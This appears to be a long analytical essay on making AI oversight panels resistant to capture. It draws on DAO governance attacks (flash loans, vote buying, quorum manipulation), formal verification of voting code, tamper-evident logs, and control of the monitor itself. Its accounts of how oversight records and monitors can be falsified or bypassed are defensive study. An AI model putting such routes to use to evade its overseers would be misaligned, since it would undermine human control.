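Members of some security councils make this comparison before they sign. They can simulate a transaction by running it on a copy of the network, then check the resulting changes against the approved text. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) compares five councils and finds large differences in their tools. Optimism's council has open-source software for inspecting and simulating transactions, including on offline computers. Taiko's has no such tools, and its emergency proposals stay encrypted until they run, which makes them especially hard to check.

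Scroll's council, which no longer exists, was given this task most explicitly. Scroll's DAO voted on a text with no code attached. The Scroll team then wrote the transaction, and the council had to confirm that it matched the text. The team also supplied step-by-step guides and checking tools. Council members often found typos and bugs in the guides, and L2BEAT once found a wrongly assigned permission, so the team had to correct the transaction.

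L2BEAT defends checking a team's work with the team's own tools. It agrees that the team's honesty can't be taken for granted, but argues that reading the code of an existing tool is much faster than writing a new one. OpenZeppelin is stricter, and concludes that signers must be able to check a transaction without relying on tools that a third party hosts. It bases this on the attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which people believed had begun on the computer of a developer at Safe, the company behind the exchange's signing software.

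Even with a good simulation, a person has to make the final comparison. Software can report that a transaction lowers a threshold from 0.2% to 0.1%, but someone has to decide whether the text disclosed the change to voters. L2BEAT's impression is that most councils have at least one member who examines each proposal in some depth, and that AI assistance makes this fairly effective. But if the others sign because they trust that member, an attacker only has to deceive or win over one person.

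### How the members voted

The recorded vote can differ from the one the voter meant to cast. From 30 April to 19 August 2021, Tally, a website that many DAO members used for voting, turned votes against proposals into votes for them. Users signed transactions that the site had prepared in a format few people could read, and the blockchain stored the wrong votes. The voters could not correct them. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the error significantly affected any result.

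Those votes all carried valid signatures, so a monitor would have counted them. Security audits might not have helped either. Nine of the 28 real incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues collected exploited interfaces or human behavior, while almost all the critical flaws that audits had found were in code and protocols.

The example panel could have its software send each member their recorded vote through a separate channel and wait for confirmation before the panel adopts a proposal. Confirmation has to come first because withdrawing a vote after adoption changes nothing. Publishing the votes within 14 days would also expose an error, but by then the decision would have taken effect.

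### What a tamper-evident log guarantees

A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible, usually through a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it. In the ten-event example, the fourth entry records that a member left, and the fifth records that the nine who remained adopted a proposal. If the secretary later deletes the fourth entry to hide the missing quorum, the fifth still contains its hash, which doesn't match the third entry that now comes before it.

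A secretary who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the panel can regularly send the latest hash to outsiders, such as a court or a newspaper. Anyone who kept that hash could detect a change to earlier entries. The same method prevents backdating. If an outside service receives the hash of the panel's reasons on 16 March, the reasons existed by that date, although the hash does not prove that the public could read them.

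None of this helps if the secretary never logs the departure, because the chain stays intact even though the record is false. A log can also leave out a whole class of events. At Scroll, the team raised two fee settings over six days, and users paid a lot in excess fees. The council was formally responsible for protecting users from abuse but had no means of monitoring these changes. The team made them through its own route, so even a perfect log of the council's decisions would have left them out.

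### Signed facts from independent sources

Taking each fact from someone other than the person who benefits from it makes false entries harder. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that take high-risk actions, such as prescribing a controlled drug. The agent first announces its proposed action and receives a random ID number for the request. It then collects signed statements from independent sources. For a prescription, one source confirms that the drug is safe with the patient's other medicines, and another confirms that the license is valid. Each statement includes the request number and an expiry time. A central program checks the signatures, numbers and expiry times, applies a fixed rule and refuses the action if anything is missing.

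The example panel could use the same procedure before registering a decision. Each member present would sign in with a personal digital key, so the secretary could no longer invent an attendee. The signature would include the number of the decision so that nobody could reuse it at another meeting. A company register could confirm who owns each member's employer, and a separate office could confirm that each member's term had not expired.

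Salfeld-Nebgen notes that a signature proves who made a statement, not that the statement is true. A source can lie, and someone can steal its key. An absent panel member could lend their key to a colleague. The facts can also change between the check and the decision. If an attendance signature is valid for 15 minutes and a member leaves after two, that member counts as present for another 13. A shorter period reduces this error but requires members to confirm their presence more often.

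The sources also have to be independent of each other. If one secretariat signs the attendance list, the conflict-of-interest check and the publication date, the program receives three signatures from one source. This would be a particular concern for the EU panel, because the AI Office helps run its secretariat. Salfeld-Nebgen built a working software proof of concept but does not report testing it against people trying to cheat it.

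Accurate attendance data can still be ambiguous. L2BEAT points out that everyone can see when a member of Arbitrum's council signs, but when a member doesn't sign, nobody knows whether they objected or were unavailable.

### Evidence that a review was real

An oversight panel's log could correctly show that 12 members approved the launch of an AI model at 14:40 without showing whether any of them had examined the safety evidence. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) studies this problem for the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement. An ordinary log records what an AI system did, when, and whether it had permission. To establish that a human could have intervened, even a tamper-evident log would also have to show that someone had the authority to stop the action at that moment and enough time to do so.

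Under Janssen's general condition, a record can support a legal finding only if it contains the legal category of each event and the relation between events on which the finding depends. For the panel's vote, the record would need to identify the file as the required safety evidence, link it to the decision, and give the time each member received access. If a 900-page file arrived at 14:30, the record proves that no serious review took place before the vote, whereas arrival three weeks earlier proves only that a review was possible.

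A record that meets the condition may still be incomplete or dishonest. Janssen writes that the condition "buys legibility, not truthfulness". Janssen plans an experiment in which three groups of experts try to answer the same questions from an ordinary log, from a log that shows how information flowed, and from one that also includes legal categories. The July 2026 version of the report has no results from the experiment.

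The errors that reviewers catch are better evidence of a real review than the reviewers' signatures. Scroll's council members kept finding mistakes, which was the strongest sign that they did their job. An AI oversight panel could log members' questions and corrections, and an outside auditor could occasionally plant an error in a file to see who reports it. The auditor would have to disclose the error before the vote, and members might resent the test. The test would also measure only attention, since a captured member could read every page, report the planted error and still vote for the company.

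## Proving the rules correct and protecting them from amendment

A monitor checks only the events that actually happen, as they happen, so it may reveal a mistake in a panel's software only after someone has exploited it. Trying to prove the software correct can reveal the mistake before the panel starts work, because a proof must cover every sequence of events the software allows. But a proof only shows that the software matches its written specification, and it doesn't stop people from changing the rules lawfully.

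### How a proof covers every history

Nobody can list all the possible histories of a panel, so proofs of invariants usually show that the invariant holds at the start and that no single action can break it. Suppose the example panel starts with no members, only one function in its software can add a member, and that function cannot add one when there are already 15. Then no sequence of appointments and departures, however long, can give the panel more than 15 members.

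Programs called provers automate this reasoning for real code. Many of the statements they check have this form:

{*p*} *C* {*q*}

The prover checks statements of the form "if *p* is true before the program *C* runs, and *C* finishes without an error, then *q* is true afterwards". For the quorum rule, *p* could be "fewer than ten members have signed in, and the panel has not adopted proposal *d*", *C* could be any function in the panel's software, and *q* could be "the panel has not adopted *d*". The prover treats the number of members and every other input as an unknown, as in algebra, instead of trying one value after another. If the statement is false, the prover can often supply a counterexample, which is a starting state and an action that break the rule.

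Such a proof can establish that the software rejects every decision with fewer than ten sign-ins, but not that ten people were in the room. A panel whose software has been proved correct therefore still needs a monitor and a truthful record.

### The flaw that the first proof missed

OpenZeppelin, the security company with a seat on Arbitrum's council, also publishes free voting code that many DAOs reuse. Certora, a company that makes a prover for blockchain programs, examined this code from 31 October to 23 November 2021. Certora's *Formal Verification Report for OpenZeppelin Governance Contracts* (2021) concluded that the code met specifications that Certora's own team had written.

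Certora returned from 9 May to 10 June 2022, as its *Formal Verification of OpenZeppelin* (2022) describes. This time it examined an extension that gives voters more time when a proposal reaches its quorum shortly before the deadline, along with some setup and token code. The main rules on voting and setup were:

| Subject | 2021 round | 2022 round |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Voting starts no earlier than submission; its start and end then stay fixed; nobody can execute or cancel a proposal before the end | A deadline never gets shorter; it can get longer only once, when a proposal reaches its quorum late |
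| Votes | Nobody votes twice or votes for someone else; the totals match the voting power used and never fall | Each new vote with any weight raises a total; votes against don't count toward the quorum |
| Results | A proposal takes effect only if it has reached its quorum and won; executed and cancelled proposals stay closed | A proposal that has reached its quorum has a start date; a nonexistent proposal has no votes or dates |
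| Powers | Only the program that executes the DAO's decisions can change the quorum | Setup code runs only once |

The 2022 rules exposed a serious flaw in code that the first round had covered. To check whether a proposal had reached its quorum, the code compared the votes with the latest quorum percentage, even if voting had ended long before. In the earlier example of a DAO with a quorum of 4%, or 400,000 votes, a proposal failed with 300,000 votes for and 50,000 against. If the DAO lowers its quorum to 3% a year later, the old proposal will have enough votes, and someone can execute it without a new vote.

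The 2021 rules came close to excluding this. Certora had proved that a proposal could take effect only if it had reached the quorum in force just before execution, but a revived proposal met that condition. Certora had also proved that nobody could change the quorum without authority, but here the DAO itself changed it. The rules kept executed and cancelled proposals closed, but not defeated ones.

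The first round also had technical gaps. The prover ran out of time on two rules for some functions, including the one that changes the quorum. Completing those proofs would not have revealed the flaw, however, because no rule on the 2021 list prohibited reviving a defeated proposal.

Even in 2022, the broken rules that Certora described were not specifically about defeated proposals. One rule required any proposal that had reached its quorum to have a start date. If the quorum falls to zero, even a proposal that nobody has submitted has enough votes, but it has no start date, so the rule breaks. A prover can find this case, but a person has to recognize that the same change in quorum could revive a defeated proposal to spend a treasury.

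OpenZeppelin agreed that the flaw was significant and changed the code so that a new quorum no longer affects past proposals. The flaw became public on 1 August 2022 as CVE-2022-31198, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2022-31198* (2022). A search of DAOs already using the code found only one proposal that someone could have revived this way, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2022-31198*. GitLab advises users who cannot install the corrected version to consider not lowering the quorum if a past proposal failed because it did not reach quorum.

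The correction did not reach projects with their own versions of the code. A report in an audit competition on Immunefi, a platform that pays people to find flaws, described the same problem in the code of Alchemix, a lending project. CodeHawks' *Quorum update can cause past defeated proposals to pass* described it again in 2025, at Regnum Aurum Acquisition Corp. In its example, a proposal to give a million from the treasury to charity gets 15% turnout and fails a 25% quorum. Six months later the quorum falls to 15%, and someone executes the donation, which the project may no longer be able to afford. The judge of the CodeHawks contest accepted the finding as valid, almost three years after OpenZeppelin's flaw became public.

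The example panel's formulas contain a worse version of this flaw. They count a present member's vote until the member withdraws it, however old the vote is. Suppose six of nine members present vote for a launch in March, and the proposal fails for lack of a quorum. In September, ten members attend a meeting on something else, including those six. Their March votes still count, so the chair could record the launch as adopted without a new vote and without any change in the quorum. A prover would find no error, since every formula holds. The panel needs another rule:

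```
ALWAYS FORALL d. fails(d) IMPLIES (ALWAYS NOT adopts(d))
```

Once a vote on proposal *d* has failed, the panel never adopts *d*. Supporters can try again, but only with a new proposal and new votes.

### What the proofs about Lido cover

Lido pools ether, Ethereum's currency, from people who want to earn rewards by staking it, which means locking it up to help secure the network. Holders of Lido's governance token vote on how the system works, so they can harm the stakers, who have no vote. A protection called Dual Governance lets stakers resist.

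Stakers who object to what the token holders are doing can use a separate program to lock the tokens that represent their ether. Once the locked total reaches a threshold, proposals have to wait, and the wait grows with the total. If enough tokens are locked, proposals stay blocked while the objectors withdraw their ether, which Lido calls a "rage quit".

Runtime Verification's *Dual Governance Formal Verification* (2025) presents proofs about this code, which the security company of that name delivered in February of that year. The main results are:

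- Nobody can schedule a proposal for execution while stakers are signaling an objection or leaving.
- During the cooldown after an objection, nobody can schedule a proposal submitted after that objection began.
- Nobody can execute a cancelled proposal, even with emergency powers.
- The largest amount that objectors have locked at one time limits how long they can delay proposals. They can't extend the delay by repeatedly locking and unlocking the same tokens.

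The last result protects the token holders from the stakers. Without it, a small group could obstruct the DAO indefinitely.

Some of the assumptions are harmless. Many of the tests assume amounts below 2⁹⁶ of ether's smallest units, or about 79 billion ether, which is hundreds of times more than exists. They also assume dates before roughly the year 3058. Other assumptions matter more. Runtime Verification replaced the staking token and the withdrawal queue with simplified models, so a mistake in the real versions could defeat the protection even if every proof is correct. Several tests covered only proposals with a single instruction.

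The proofs also cover who may use certain powers, but not whether those people use them well. One committee can declare an emergency, and another can then execute scheduled proposals or hand control to an emergency authority. The program that carries out major decisions can shorten the delays, appoint different committees and replace the governance system. Runtime Verification proved that these changes work when the right program requests them and fail otherwise. If stakers don't notice a harmful change in time, or don't lock enough tokens, the software will follow its specification and remove their protection.

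### A vote that lowered its own quorum

In October 2026 the DAO behind Abracadabra, a lending project, voted to shut the project down. Its currency had long since lost its link to the dollar, and the plan offered holders four cents on the dollar. A first vote in late September had drawn just over 100 million tokens, short of the quorum of 3 billion. The second proposal changed only the quorum, which it declared to be 300 million tokens, then worth about $26,000, according to *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026).

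Two accounts voted. The proposal's author cast 100 million votes, most of them with tokens bought using money from a wallet labeled as the project's treasury. That wallet cast the other 296 million votes, without which the proposal would have missed even the new quorum by 200 million.

The website that hosted the vote displayed the result as "rejected" because its settings still contained the old quorum. The project's team treated the proposal as passed. The website had applied the rule correctly, but it could only report the result, and the people in charge could act regardless of what it displayed.

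The team had an argument for changing the quorum. According to the proposal, only about a billion tokens existed, so no vote could reach the quorum of 3 billion. Former team members held the keys to the website's settings, and nobody could contact them. Under the old rule the DAO could no longer decide anything, including how to fix the rule. That is a good reason for a new quorum but not for letting the treasury vote. Holders also had reason to be suspicious. White reports in *Abracadabra proposes winding down after string of hacks* that the project's wallets had moved about $8.3 million in July without explanation, and that the first shutdown proposal didn't mention this money.

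Abracadabra applied a new quorum to the vote that introduced it, while OpenZeppelin's code applied new quorums to votes that had already failed. Applying a change only to proposals submitted after it takes effect prevents both problems. Abracadabra would then have needed a valid vote on the quorum before it could vote on the shutdown. Because that vote would have faced a quorum that was impossible to meet, someone with authority over the quorum would have had to fix it first.

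### Rules that survive their own vote

A rule offers little protection if it is easy to change. If the example panel could change its rules by an ordinary decision, six members at a meeting of ten could abolish the quorum. A few of them could then meet alone and decide whatever they liked. A monitor would find no violation in either the vote to abolish the quorum or the later meetings.

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, studied which voting rules would survive a vote on whether to replace them. Suppose a proposal needs *s* votes to pass, and changing *s* takes *S* votes. The pair is self-stable if, for every alternative threshold *s*′:

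(number of voters who prefer *s*′ to *s*) < *S*

A single rule is self-stable if this holds when the group uses the same threshold for ordinary decisions and for changing that threshold (*S* = *s*). In the model, voters differ in how often they expect to favor a proposal, and each prefers the threshold that most often gives the result they want.

If all 15 members of the example panel attend every meeting and are equally likely to support any given proposal, they would all rather pass ordinary proposals with eight votes than with 12. The two thresholds give different results only when eight to 11 members support a proposal. In each of these cases supporters outnumber opponents, so a member who doesn't yet know their own position is more likely to be among the supporters. Members would therefore vote 15–0 to replace a threshold of 12 with one of eight, whereas a threshold of eight is self-stable.

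The result changes if the panel is divided. Suppose nine members each support 90% of proposed launches, the other six each support 10%, and they all decide independently. With these numbers, each of the nine would do best with a threshold of five, because five of them could then approve a launch even if the other four disagreed. The nine could lower the threshold from eight if eight votes were enough to change it, but not if the change took 12. No other threshold has more support, so requiring eight votes to approve a launch and 12 to change that threshold is self-stable.

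This is a good reason for the example panel's 12-vote rule, but the protection depends on three conditions. The rule must apply to changes to itself, or eight members could first reduce the 12 to eight and then change everything else. The number of seats must be hard to change, because 12 votes would not be a majority on a panel of 31. The members must not all owe their seats to the same interest. The model leaves out how members are chosen, but an appointing authority that picks 12 allies can rewrite every rule.

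### Who can amend Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's charter protects its Long-Term Benefit Trust more strongly than the trust's own agreement does. As of 7 October 2026, before the company's stock market listing, the charter gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, according to loops. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities in several classes of shares.

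The trust agreement, however, has its own amendment rules. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes three routes:

| Who agrees to the change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Trustees and stockholders | None stated |
| Trustees and directors | Only until the trustees gain the power to elect a majority of the board |
| Stockholders alone | A supermajority, which grows over time |

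The trustees can now elect a majority of the board, so on these terms the route through the directors has closed. The route through the stockholders alone matters most for capture, since it needs no trustee's consent. According to the 2023 description, this route is a failsafe against the trustees' actions, and the supermajority it requires rises as experience accumulates and the company's technology grows more powerful. The description doesn't include a percentage for the supermajority.

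The listing changed who holds the votes. Besides the founders' controlling share, Anthropic's filing creates a class of shares that lets other employees vote, but only on limited matters. The trust is supposed to keep the company to its purpose, but if Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the founders and these employees can remove the trust's protection, though only by acting together.

The balance may shift as founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share lapses once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left. The stockholders would then be more scattered and might find it harder to assemble a supermajority against the trust.

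To check an amendment to the trust, a monitor would need the exact percentage that makes up a supermajority, the classes of shares that count toward it and the dates on which it rises, because the word "supermajority" alone is not precise enough for a formula. Public access to the full agreement would also let outsiders look for weaker routes, such as a way to change how the trustees choose their successors.

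### Who controls the monitor

Someone who can edit the monitor can change the panel's rules without a vote. For example, the quorum formula depends on the definition of "present". If a technician changes that definition to include anyone who has signed in during the past day, two members who left hours ago can complete a quorum. The formula still requires ten members, and the record contains no amendment.

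The panel should therefore treat each change to the specification as an amendment. It can record a hash of the approved version and add a rule:

```
ALWAYS FORALL v. installs(v) IMPLIES
    EXISTS d. (NOT revokes(d) SINCE (amends(d) AND approves(d, v)))
```

Someone may install version *v* of the specification only if the panel has already adopted an amendment that approves *v* and has not revoked it since. But the installed software can't be the only program that checks this rule, because someone could deliberately leave the check out of a new version. A court, a university or a newspaper could run its own copy of the monitor on the published record.

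A monitor that only reports violations is easy to run in several copies. Enforcement is harder to share, because the software that registers decisions usually runs in one place and has one set of administrative keys. Splitting these keys among several holders, as with the hardware for AI chips, keeps anyone from changing the software alone. The panel also needs a way to replace holders who disappear, or it could end up like Abracadabra.

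Sharing software between institutions creates another danger. In 2021 Certora found that two DAOs using the same program to execute their decisions could attack each other. One DAO could raise the support required to submit a proposal in the other so high that nobody could submit one. OpenZeppelin advised against sharing the program. Two AI oversight panels could have the same weakness if they ran on one installation managed by a common secretariat.

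A decision can also take effect without appearing in the log that the monitor reads. Certora noted in 2022 that if a second party had permission to execute decisions directly, the voting program would never log the proposal as executed. OpenZeppelin considered this unlikely to have significant consequences. But a monitor that relied on this log would treat a completed decision as still waiting, which could be serious.

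Urgent repairs are the main reason to give anyone special access. If a software mistake blocks a panel from stopping a dangerous AI model, waiting weeks for 12 votes may be worse than trusting a few people with emergency keys. Under Lido's arrangement, the committee that declares emergencies loses this power on a set date, and both committees lose their positions when an emergency ends. An AI panel could copy this, so that once the keys had been used, nobody could use them again without a new vote.

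### When protection locks in a mistake

A high threshold for amendments protects bad rules as well as good ones. The example panel's affiliation rule counts only employers, which lets one AI company fund the institutes that employ six members. Suppose the other nine notice this loophole and propose a broader definition of affiliation. They need 12 votes, so the six can keep the loophole open unless at least three of them support the change.

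Rules can also become impossible to change without anyone intending it. In 2021 Certora pointed out that a DAO using OpenZeppelin's code could set the number of tokens needed to submit a proposal so high that nobody could submit one, even to lower the number. A rise in the token's price could have the same effect by making enough tokens unaffordable. OpenZeppelin declined to build in a maximum, because a sensible limit for one DAO could be absurd for another. A prover can at least check for this problem before launch. For the example panel, it would search for reachable states in which no sequence of permitted actions could change the rules, and it would find one whenever four seats stay empty.

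One solution is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. The panel could shorten its publication deadline or strengthen its affiliation rule by an ordinary majority, but would need 12 votes to reverse either change. This would work against the six members with funding from one company if at least one of them attended, because the other nine could then adopt the broader definition at a meeting of ten. It works poorly for the quorum, since neither raising nor lowering it is clearly stricter. A higher quorum stops small groups from acting alone, but also makes boycotts easier.

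Another solution lets a minority delay a change instead of blocking it forever. Lido's stakers can delay a decision for longer by locking more tokens, up to a proved limit. On the example panel, nine votes might be enough for an amendment if each member who voted against it added a month before it took effect. Six opponents would then have half a year to alert the public, a court or the appointing authority. A captured majority could still win if nobody outside responded, so this suits a panel whose record outsiders read. Otherwise, the fixed threshold of 12 is safer, provided an outside authority can repair the rules when the panel cannot.

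## Testing the rules against bought and borrowed votes

A high voting threshold protects an institution only while votes are hard to collect. Attackers have collected votes in DAOs by buying or borrowing governance tokens, sometimes for a tiny fraction of the money those votes controlled.

Control of tokens was the most common method in the 28 incidents that Feichtinger and colleagues studied. It played a part in 14 of them, human error or deception in nine, flaws in code or protocols in nine, and bribery in four. The numbers add up to more than 28 because eight incidents combined methods. Audits mainly find code flaws, so they would have given little warning of attacks that relied on control of tokens.

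*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the voting rules of 48 DAOs, chosen in May 2024 from those with the largest treasuries. In 15 of them, nobody had to certify a result and nobody could veto it. All but four of the 48 let a large holder swing a vote in its last minutes without giving others time to respond. Seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, combined the three weaknesses behind the 2024 takeover of Compound: anyone could buy votes on the market, late votes could decide the result, and nobody could cancel it. These figures count the DAOs that were exposed, not those an attacker could have afforded to take over, and some DAOs may have changed their rules since.

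Low turnout makes the problem worse. Many DAOs require holders to register their tokens before a vote begins, by assigning the votes to themselves or to a representative. Feichtinger and colleagues measured 26 DAOs in March 2024 and found that, on average, holders voted with only 5% of all tokens. In six of the DAOs, at least one account held more tokens than all holders together had registered, so its owner could have registered them and outvoted everyone else. Hifi's DAO had three such accounts.

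### Beanstalk and the flash loan

Beanstalk runs a digital currency meant to keep a stable value. On 17 April 2022, an attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion, enough to get two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk's DAO. With that majority, the attacker used an emergency function to carry out a proposal immediately. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attack caused about $182 million in damage and earned the attacker about $76 million.

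The two-thirds rule worked as written, but Beanstalk had no snapshot of earlier token balances, so tokens that the attacker had borrowed moments before counted in full. A snapshot from one block earlier would have stopped the attack, because a flash loan doesn't last from one block to the next. A higher threshold would have been much weaker protection, since the attacker could have tried to borrow more.

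The emergency function removed the other obstacle by letting a large majority skip the waiting time, presumably so that the DAO could respond quickly to a crisis. If the wait had been compulsory, the attacker could still have won the vote, but people would have had time to withdraw their money.

### Compound and the last 34 minutes

The DAO of Compound, a lending project, did use snapshots. In March 2024, it fixed voting power almost two days after someone submitted a proposal, so a flash loan was useless. Pahari and colleagues found that the attackers instead used 29 accounts to acquire about 564,000 tokens through exchanges over four months. The attackers borrowed another 118,000 with ordinary loans against collateral, which can last for weeks.

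The attackers' first two proposals failed, and fewer people voted against each new one, probably because they expected it to fail too. On the third, in July 2024, the attackers cast 82% of the votes in favor during the last 34 minutes. The proposal received about 682,000 votes in favor, almost exactly the number of tokens the attackers held, so hardly anyone else can have supported it. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes and would have failed without the borrowed tokens.

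Compound's snapshot and majority rule both worked as designed. They made the attack slower and more expensive, since the buyers had to hold their tokens for months and risk a fall in the price. Opponents also underestimated the attackers, who people on the DAO's forum suspected had around 325,000 tokens, less than half the real number.

Pahari and colleagues think a longer vote would probably have defeated the proposal. More votes were available, since holders cast only 22% of Compound's registered votes on average in the period Feichtinger and colleagues measured. A veto authority could also have cancelled the result, and Compound created one after the attack.

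### Term and the $951 majority

Term Labs, the company behind the lending project Term Finance, offered vaults that pooled depositors' money and invested it. Each vault had its own DAO. Depositors could vote only after converting their vault shares into a separate voting token, and almost none did. When an attacker arrived in August 2026, only one account, holding 0.05 voting tokens, could vote in the main vault's DAO, according to Nexus Mutual's *Term Finance Governance Takeover*.

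On 17 August the attacker deposited half an ether and converted the shares into voting tokens. Sentora's *Governance as an Attack Surface* values the deposit at about $951. It bought 0.017% of the vault's shares but gave the attacker 90.66% of its voting tokens. For five smaller vaults, which had no voters, $5 each was enough. Six days later the attacker took about $8.5 million from the six vaults.

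The Term Labs takeover broke none of the voting rules. According to Anmol (2026) in *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)*, a proposal needed more than 50% support and at least 5% participation, and voting lasted about six days. But the 5% was measured against the voting tokens in existence, not everyone's deposits. The main vault had 0.535 voting tokens, so someone with about $66 worth could meet the participation requirement alone. In *~$10.26M Lost* (2026), the security firm BlockSec says the support and participation checks correctly implemented majority voting, so a proof that the code matched its specification would not have revealed the problem.

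A participation rule based on all deposits would have made the attack more expensive, but still profitable. Five percent of the main vault's shares were worth about $349,000 on the day of the theft. An attacker who deposited that much could have emptied the vault of $6.8 million and recovered the deposit in the process. The rule would have excluded attackers without much capital, but to stop the others, someone would still have had to vote against the proposal or cancel it.

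Term also had an execution delay of seven days. The proposal's first instruction set it to zero, and the rest of the proposal then ran at once. A rule that covers every decision, including one about the delay itself, would have prevented this:

```
ALWAYS FORALL d. executes(d) IMPLIES ONCE[7,∞) passes(d)
```

Here ONCE[7,∞) φ means that φ was true at some moment at least seven days ago. The rule requires the vote on decision *d* to have passed at least seven days before anyone executes *d*. In Term's case the interval was 12 seconds. The rule works only if the vote cannot change the program that enforces it. Because nobody at Term was responsible for cancelling harmful decisions, seven more days would have helped only if depositors had used that time.

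They had already had six. The attacker's proposal was public throughout, under the title "Veto strategy vault parameter change", which the routine proposals also used. Its instructions were to vote yes to veto the change. An early analysis by Sawinyh (2026), in *Term Finance*, accepted this and concluded that the attacker had needed no majority, only for depositors not to object. BlockSec's later analysis of the code found that yes votes had to outnumber no votes for the proposal to pass. If so, any depositor who followed the instructions would have voted for the theft.

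Four hours after the theft, Sawinyh found that the vault still reported assets of 2,926 ether, because its software had recorded the stolen money as an investment. A monitor with the rule "Reported assets never fall by more than 5% in a day" would not have detected the theft.

### When the attacker supplies the quorum

A quorum is meant to show that enough people care about a decision, but when few others vote, it is also the number of tokens an attacker has to buy. In the earlier example of a DAO with 10 million tokens and a 4% quorum, an attacker needs 400,000 tokens to meet the quorum alone. At five cents each, these cost $20,000, whether the treasury holds $10,000 or $10 million.

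Neutron, a blockchain whose developers had stopped all but maintenance work, lost control of two applications holding about $9.5 million in this way in September 2026. Toon (2026) reports in *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack* that the attacker spent $20,199 on tokens and passed a proposal called "AI Agent Takeover". According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), the proposal had a shortened voting period, and the attacker committed the tokens 12 minutes before the vote closed. A snapshot at the start of voting would have excluded those tokens. Like Beanstalk, Neutron had a fast route for decisions, which the attacker used.

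According to Sentora, the data service DefiLlama counted five such attacks in 2026 before the one on Term, with total losses of about $25.1 million. BonkDAO lost $20 million of this on 6 July. In March, according to The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026), someone bought about $1,800 worth of tokens and used them to back a proposal that put $1.08 million at risk at the lending project Moonwell. Sentora expects more attacks, because the tokens of smaller projects have lost value faster than the treasuries they control, and AI models can now search public code and voting records for targets.

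### When a takeover pays

An attacker who buys votes makes a profit if:

*G* > (*B* − *R*) + *F*

where *G* is the money the attacker can take and keep, *B* is the cost of buying the tokens, *R* is what they bring on resale, and *F* covers fees and interest. If the attack succeeds only with probability *p*, the attacker can expect a profit when *pG* is greater than the right-hand side. This assumes that the costs are the same whether it succeeds or fails.

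For Term, *G* was about $8.47 million. The attacker's two wallets started with one ether each, so the votes and fees cost at most about $4,800, even if *R* was zero. The profit was therefore at least 99.9% of the money taken, and the attack would have been worth trying even with a 1 in 1,700 chance of success.

A flash loan removes the resale loss, since the borrower returns the same tokens moments later and pays only a fee. Buyers have more to lose, because a successful attack usually makes the tokens worth less. For the same reason, Feichtinger and colleagues advise DAOs to leave out their own tokens when they estimate how attractive their treasury is. Measured this way, the Ampleforth DAO's treasury was worth about five times as much as all the registered votes in March 2024. That made the DAO look like an easy target, but the two largest decentralized exchanges offered only about 9% of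 the tokens an attacker would have needed, and buying more would have driven up the price.

The formula includes the attacker's gain but leaves out everyone else's losses. In the Beanstalk attack, the damage was more than twice the attacker's profit. An institution can therefore be worth attacking even when the gain is small compared with the harm.

### What each defense stops

Some defenses raise the cost of votes, some reduce what an attacker can take, and others make an attack more likely to fail, but all of them also affect honest voters.

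| Defense | What it stops | What gets past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot before voting | Flash loans and votes bought during the vote | Tokens bought or borrowed earlier | Opponents who register too late cannot vote either |
| Execution delay | Nothing by itself, but people can leave or cancel the decision | A proposal that can switch off the delay | Urgent repairs take longer |
| Longer voting after late votes | Surprises in the last minutes | A majority that nobody can outvote | Slower decisions |
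| Participation rule based on all tokens | Cheap majorities among a handful of voters | Attackers who can afford the quorum | More valid proposals fail |
| Spending limit | Loss of the whole treasury at once | Repeated smaller withdrawals | Large valid payments take longer |
| Veto authority | Proposals it recognizes as harmful in time | Proposals it misses or supports | A few people can overrule the majority |
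| Halt of the whole network | Movement of stolen money | Money that has already left | Nobody else can make transactions |

Once a snapshot has fixed the voting power, an attacker can sell the tokens and keep the votes. In November 2023 someone bought tokens in Indexed Finance, a project for managing investments, proposed to take over its funds, voted and sold the tokens again, all within ten hours. Selling so soon kept the risk of a resale loss small. Many DAOs guard against this by letting anyone cancel a proposal if its author no longer holds enough tokens. Indexed Finance had such a rule, but nobody used it, and the proposal failed only because opponents narrowly outvoted it.

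Of the 24 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' sample that vote on a blockchain, nine had no execution delay, and the rest had delays of one to three days. Sentora adds that a delay protects depositors only if it gives them enough time to withdraw, so a seven-day delay doesn't protect someone who needs ten days.

Four DAOs in the sample protected against late votes. Angle, Origin and Frax extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. An attacker might get around this by casting enough votes to meet the quorum early and holding back the rest, so it would be safer to extend the vote whenever the leading side changes near the end. On the last day of voting, Lido allows only votes against a proposal. This prevents a late takeover, but a large opponent can wait until the last day to block a proposal, when supporters can no longer respond.

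Of these defenses, spending limits are the most like a monitor's invariants. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a proposal to hold every outgoing payment for, say, 24 hours and reverse it automatically if it breaks a rule, such as a limit on total withdrawals. They warn that such rules are hard to get right. In a panic, thousands of honest depositors withdrawing their savings can look just like a theft.

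### Who acts on the alarm

A delay gives people time to respond, but somebody has to notice the problem and have the power to act. Pahari and colleagues found that ten of Feichtinger's 28 incidents were attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens. They write that in each of the five attempts that failed, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. At Venus, for example, most votes supported a proposal to gain control of the treasury, but the veto authority cancelled it. Yuan Finance also had a veto authority, but it did not act, and the attack succeeded.

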